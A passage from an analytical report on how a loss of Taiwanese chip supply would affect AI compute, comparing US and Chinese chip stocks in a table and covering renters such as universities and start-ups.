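Anthropic has made two choices that make sense when demand is uncertain but would leave it worse off if chip supply failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans around a low-growth scenario, so a stop in supply would leave it with a fleet sized for that scenario. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a mild version of this problem in the spring, when Anthropic capped use at peak hours and OpenAI responded by promising to double its limits. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, the company also secures data centre space early but delays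 choosing accelerators until it knows what it needs, so after a stop it could have buildings and power but no chips to install.

### The United States and China

The case that the United States has more to lose than China rests on American companies' reliance on Taiwanese suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's Rubin systems depend on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, AMD's newest systems on several Taiwanese assemblers, and OpenAI's first in-house chip on TSMC.

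The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead over China. China relies on chips made in Taiwan too, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling them to China and pursue smugglers harder. American companies also start with a larger stock of chips. The post describes these points as mostly speculation and calls for modeling, since the balance depends on how quickly each country's production grows.

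A rough version of that model needs a starting stock and a yearly supply for each side:

- *American stock:* 39 million H100e at the end of 2026, the five hyperscalers' 71% share of 55 million. Other American owners would add to this, though some of the chips are abroad.
- *Chinese stock:* 3 million H100e, which is an assumption. Huawei made about 1.5 million in 2025 and 2026 together, and the other half allows for Nvidia chips and other Chinese designs.
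- *Chinese supply:* Huawei's 2026 output of about 0.9 million H100e, multiplied by the same factor every year.
- *American supply:* either nothing, or everything that surviving plants make after the destruction of Taiwan's fabs (3.5 million H100e in the first year and 1.9 times as much each year after that).

Both sides lose 5% of their stock a year. After three years, the American stock is 33 million H100e with no new supply and 56 million with the survivors' output.

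| Chinese output each year | Chinese stock after 3 years | American lead, no new supply | American lead, with survivors' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 3.3 million H100e | 10 times | 17 times |
| Stays flat | 5.1 million | 6.5 times | 11 times |
| Grows 1.5-fold | 8.8 million | 3.8 times | 6.3 times |
| Doubles | 14.8 million | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Grows 3.5-fold | 54 million | China ahead | About equal |

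If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the United States would lose far more compute than China. With no shock and slowing growth, the American stock would reach about 266 million H100e in three years. Losing the fabs would cut that by about four-fifths. If Chinese output stayed flat, the American stock would be about 11 times China's instead of about 52 times.

The United States is much less likely to lose its lead altogether. To overtake it, China would have to increase its output about 3.5-fold every year if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, or 2.9-fold if American companies received no new chips. Huawei's output grew by about half in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to make only about as much in 2028 as in 2026 if it has to use Chinese memory alone. If China started with 6 million H100e instead of 3 million, each total in the table would rise by only 2.6 million.

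China's reliance on foreign chips now matters less to this argument than the size of the American chip stock, because export controls have already cut off most of China's foreign supply. Smuggled Nvidia servers are the main supply that a war could still take away.

Chinese fabs' reliance on foreign machines could matter more. According to the forum post, a war would probably disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwan's, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs. But if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew their engineers, Chinese output could shrink for lack of parts, as in the table's first row. The post also covers the case where each side disables the other's fabs, in which case the balance of compute would depend on existing stocks.

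Even a precise ratio of compute would be only a rough guide to which country had the better models. The Council on Foreign Relations says people generally put the American lead in AI at months, even though American companies have many times more compute. Chinese developers have been accused of training on the output of American models, which would save them compute. If they do, they could continue after a shock for as long as they had access to those models.

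### Countries, universities and start-ups that rent

Most countries have no hyperscaler, so their companies and public bodies depend heavily on chips that American firms own. The November rule on Chinese access to foreign data centres shows that Washington can decide who may use American chips even abroad. In a severe shortage it might use similar rules to favour domestic users, though no such plan is public.

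Some smaller countries would have something to trade for accelerators. South Korea would still make most of the world's HBM after the loss of Taiwan, and the Netherlands would control the EUV machines needed to rebuild chip production. A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres could demand a share of their capacity, but the owners could respond by withholding software and repairs.

Universities usually have fixed budgets. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, $1 million a year rents 42 H100s around the clock. The same money would rent 20 if prices rose 2.1-fold and 10 if they rose 4.3-fold. A university with its own machines would be much better off. Renting as many H100s as the Delta supercomputer has, 608, would cost $14.6 million a year at October's price. Universities with idle machines could share them with those that have none.

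A start-up's position would depend on when its lease ends. A start-up that rents by the hour might find nothing available, since providers were already turning away small orders in early 2026. One with three years left on its contract would hold a lease worth several times what it pays, and might earn more by subletting the chips than by selling its product. Some start-ups that rented too many servers in 2026 would be in that position, provided their contracts allow subletting and their providers stay in business.
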